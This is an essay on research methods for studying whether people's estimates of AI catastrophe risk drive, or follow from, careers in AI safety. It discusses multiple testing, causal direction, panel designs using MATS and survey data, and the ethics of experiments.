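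That result would be fairly persuasive if Berg and colleagues had run only one test. But if someone compared eight traits with 20 opinions and none of them were related, about eight of the 160 pairs would still have a *p* below 0.05. Berg and colleagues recommend follow-up studies with a narrower scope. They also released their data and an analysis tool, which help others check the results but also make it easier to find new false positives.

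Field asked experts to rate nine statements and say when humanity should build AGI, which gives 45 pairs of answers. If none of the answers were related, about two pairs would still pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. Field's diagram of linked beliefs shows only correlations that pass this threshold and are at least 0.25. This filter removes most false links, but it also favours correlations that chance has made look stronger than they are. Chance is unlikely to explain the two clusters that Field found, because so many of the links fit together.

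Better ways to handle many tests include registering hypotheses in advance and adjusting *p*-values for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, registered 69 hypotheses before running three experiments with 10,800 members of the public. Some participants read headlines about existential risk, and others read none. In one comparison, the headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, with a *p* of 0.04, which rose to 0.25 after adjustment. The effect is probably real, because it remained significant after adjustment in two other comparisons, but the 0.04 alone would have been weak evidence.

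Researchers can also check whether a result holds in new groups. A set of 31 analyses of MATS data has no overall correction for multiple tests and relies mainly on such replication. In three cohorts, a coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. Researchers studying p(doom) could choose one main test in advance, such as whether applicants' estimates predict who works on AI safety two years later, and treat everything else as exploratory.

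### A correlation can miss a curve

In the *p* × *t* model, the motive to work on safety may rise with the risk estimate and then fall. Suppose five people have estimates of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and motives of strength 9, 21, 25, 21 and 9. The correlation is zero, even though the estimate completely determines the motive. The correlation would be strongly positive among the three people with the lowest estimates and strongly negative among the three with the highest.

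Plotting the answers or comparing people with low, middling and high estimates would reveal this pattern, but the comparison needs enough people in each group. Only nine summit respondents estimated 70% or more. If 78% of the other 50 stayed in the field, a follow-up could reliably detect a difference only if retention among the nine was about 30% or lower.

### Why a larger survey would not show direction

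Suppose a survey covers 100 people who work on AI safety and 100 similar people who don't. In the first group, 60% give high estimates of the risk of catastrophe, compared with 20% in the second. This result could have come about in at least two ways.

| What happened | High estimates before anyone chose a career: future safety workers | High estimates before anyone chose a career: others | High estimates at the time of the survey: safety workers | High estimates at the time of the survey: others |
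|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried people entered the field | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| People became worried after entering | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20% |

A survey of 200,000 people would give more precise percentages, but it still couldn't distinguish between these histories. Only the earlier estimates differ.

Even the survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues can't separate cause from correlation. Respondents who had thought a lot about whether AI might cause human extinction gave a median risk of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the question may have raised their estimates, or people who were already worried may have thought about it more. The difference also didn't appear on a question about how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be, where both groups gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 5%.

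Hearing arguments can change people's estimates within an hour or so. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke about the book at Harvard. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments and audience questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compare the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after the event. The mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 51% to 57%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

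People who knew less about the subject were more likely to change their estimates. Of the 15 people with only a little prior exposure, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

Before the event, familiarity with the subject had no significant correlation with risk estimates. Afterwards the correlation was −0.25, the same size as the summit's, and with 89 people it was statistically significant. It appeared because newcomers had become more worried. Someone who had surveyed the audience only afterwards might have concluded that learning about AI risk makes people less worried.

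The event had no control group, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk. The audience had also chosen to attend an event with an alarming title. The survey is therefore weak evidence about how much a talk changes people's lasting beliefs, and it provides no evidence about careers.

Years of safety work could have larger effects in either direction. People may also adjust their beliefs to fit their jobs. Someone who gave up a high salary for safety work has a reason to believe that the danger justifies the sacrifice. A high salary for making AI more powerful gives people a reason to believe the danger is small, and Kestin and Soares suggest that career choices could bias AI researchers towards low estimates.

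Opposite effects could also cancel out. Suppose people who enter the field have an average p(doom) of 30%, while similar people who stay out have an average of 20%. If two years of safety work lowers the first group's average to 20%, a survey taken then will show no difference between the groups, even though worry led people into the field and experience then reassured them.

### What a better study would measure

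Researchers could distinguish most of these possibilities with a panel study, asking people for their estimates before they enter the field and every year afterwards. Applicants to training programmes would be a good group to start with, because many of them may be about to change careers.

The application form should have separate questions about p(doom), timelines and tractability. The p(doom) question should specify the event, the deadline and what to assume about future safety work. The tractability question should be about how much difference applicants expect their own work to make. Asking some applicants again a few weeks later would show how much of the variation is noise. The programme should keep the answers from the people who choose participants, and tell applicants so.

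The researchers should then follow accepted and rejected applicants for at least several years. With applicants' consent, they could use staff pages, publications and professional profiles to trace people who stop replying, including those who have left. They should also record job offers, funding and reasons for leaving.

Hours and output need separate measures. Asking about hours in several randomly chosen weeks each year would work better than asking about a typical week, since some people alternate between overwork and exhaustion. Specialists who don't know a person's risk estimate could judge the quality of a few pieces of that person's work. Counting publications is easier, but publications take time to appear. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 26 of 42 fellows in one cohort had published something after about two years, compared with only 12 of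 87 in a later cohort after about six months.

With these records, researchers could test whether p(doom) in one year predicts a career change in the next among people who had similar jobs in the first year, and whether a career change predicts a later change in p(doom). Temperament or friendships could still affect both p(doom) and career changes, so the first questionnaire should cover them, although no questionnaire can cover every such factor.

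Comparing applicants who narrowly got into a programme such as MATS with those who narrowly missed out would provide stronger evidence on whether entering the field changes beliefs. If luck largely decided who got in, the two groups should have had similar estimates at the start, and a later difference would probably come from the programme or the career it led to. MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026 and waitlisted about 63 other applicants. If all of them answered a later survey, and their estimates varied as much as those at the summit, the survey could reliably detect a difference of about ten percentage points in average p(doom). The comparison would be less convincing if mentors had offered places to clearly stronger applicants.

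### Existing data that could help

MATS has much of the information needed for such a study. Its records link applicants across datasets, and it tracks alumni publications. If all of its roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had given a p(doom), and researchers later found out where they all worked, the study could compare the more worried half with the less worried half. Assuming about 40% of applicants end up working on AI safety, this comparison could reliably detect a gap of about six percentage points between the two halves in the share who do.

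But no published account of the application form mentions a question about p(doom). The nearest measure is the theory-of-change score, which MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes as how closely an applicant's ranking of AI risks matched a reference order. The score doesn't measure how likely applicants think catastrophe is, or how much they expect their work to help. Mentors shortlisted about 15% of applicants in the top fifth on this score, compared with 4% in the bottom fifth. Applicants have a reason to guess the preferred order, so their rankings may not reflect what they believe.

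Following rejected applicants looks feasible. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 567 people, about a quarter of the total, said they had applied before. Many rejected applicants evidently stay interested for at least a while. The form had no question about when they had applied, but MATS could try to find the dates in its earlier records.

80,000 Hours has surveyed people who want to work on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and now collects the same information through accounts on its website. This could help researchers find people before they enter the field, but 80,000 Hours shares the answers with more than 100 potential employers and co-founders, so people may not give an honest p(doom) there. Most questions are also optional, and people gave their details to find jobs. Researchers should therefore ask for new consent and send a separate, confidential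 questionnaire.

The annual survey of LessWrong readers asks for probabilities, including that of a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of humanity before 2100, and its organiser tries to keep the wording the same from year to year. Some respondents provide a code that lets the organiser compare their answers across years. Answers from a few hundred such people could show whether their estimates changed before or after they moved into safety work, if enough of them made that move. But the question covers catastrophes from any cause. The survey also doesn't collect email addresses, so the organiser can't contact people who stop taking part, and readers who lose interest in AI risk may be among the first to stop.

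A panel that already tracks beliefs could add questions about careers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey of AI experts, members of the public and people with strong forecasting records. The institute has since asked the panel for the probability that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). When it repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040 after nine months, experts expected a larger impact (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that repeated questions may help separate genuine changes of mind from noise. The main drawback is that many experts have settled careers, so few may move into or out of safety work within three years.

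### Could an experiment settle the question?

Researchers could give a randomly chosen group of people information that raises their risk estimates, then compare their careers with those of people who didn't receive it. Random assignment would make the two groups similar on average in temperament, friendships and everything else, so a later difference in their careers would be evidence that the information caused it.

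The main practical problem is that the effects on careers would probably be tiny. In two of the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Field found no significant change among AI experts after a short reading. If a text raised the share of people who entered AI safety from 10% to 11%, a study would need about 15,000 people in each group to detect the difference with 80% power.

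A text could also affect readers' careers by some route other than p(doom), for example by making AGI seem closer or introducing them to an organisation that is hiring. One solution would be to test separate texts, one about the size of the risk and another about what researchers can do to reduce it. The first could raise p(doom) without making people more willing to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising the public, while risks to jobs and children were the strongest. People who might become safety researchers could respond very differently, but the result is a reason to measure motivation separately from p(doom).

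Ethics limits how strong an experiment could be. Researchers shouldn't exaggerate the risk of extinction to test whether people quit their jobs, or falsely reassure people who might otherwise do useful safety work. Even accurate information could cause lasting anxiety or lead someone to give up a secure income. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments gave informed consent, and a university ethics committee approved the research, but they only read headlines and answered questions. An experiment that followed people's careers would need consent to long-term tracking, a way to withdraw, and support for anyone it distressed. It also couldn't be anonymous in the way the Harvard survey was.

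A lottery for places among similarly qualified applicants would be a stronger test of how a programme affects both careers and beliefs. But it could deny someone an important opportunity, and mentors at MATS choose their own fellows. A more acceptable experiment would vary the order of accurate material in an introductory course, with half the participants reading first about the size of the risk and half about ways to reduce it. Everyone would have the same information by the end, but researchers could compare the groups only before then, which is probably too soon for many people to have changed careers.
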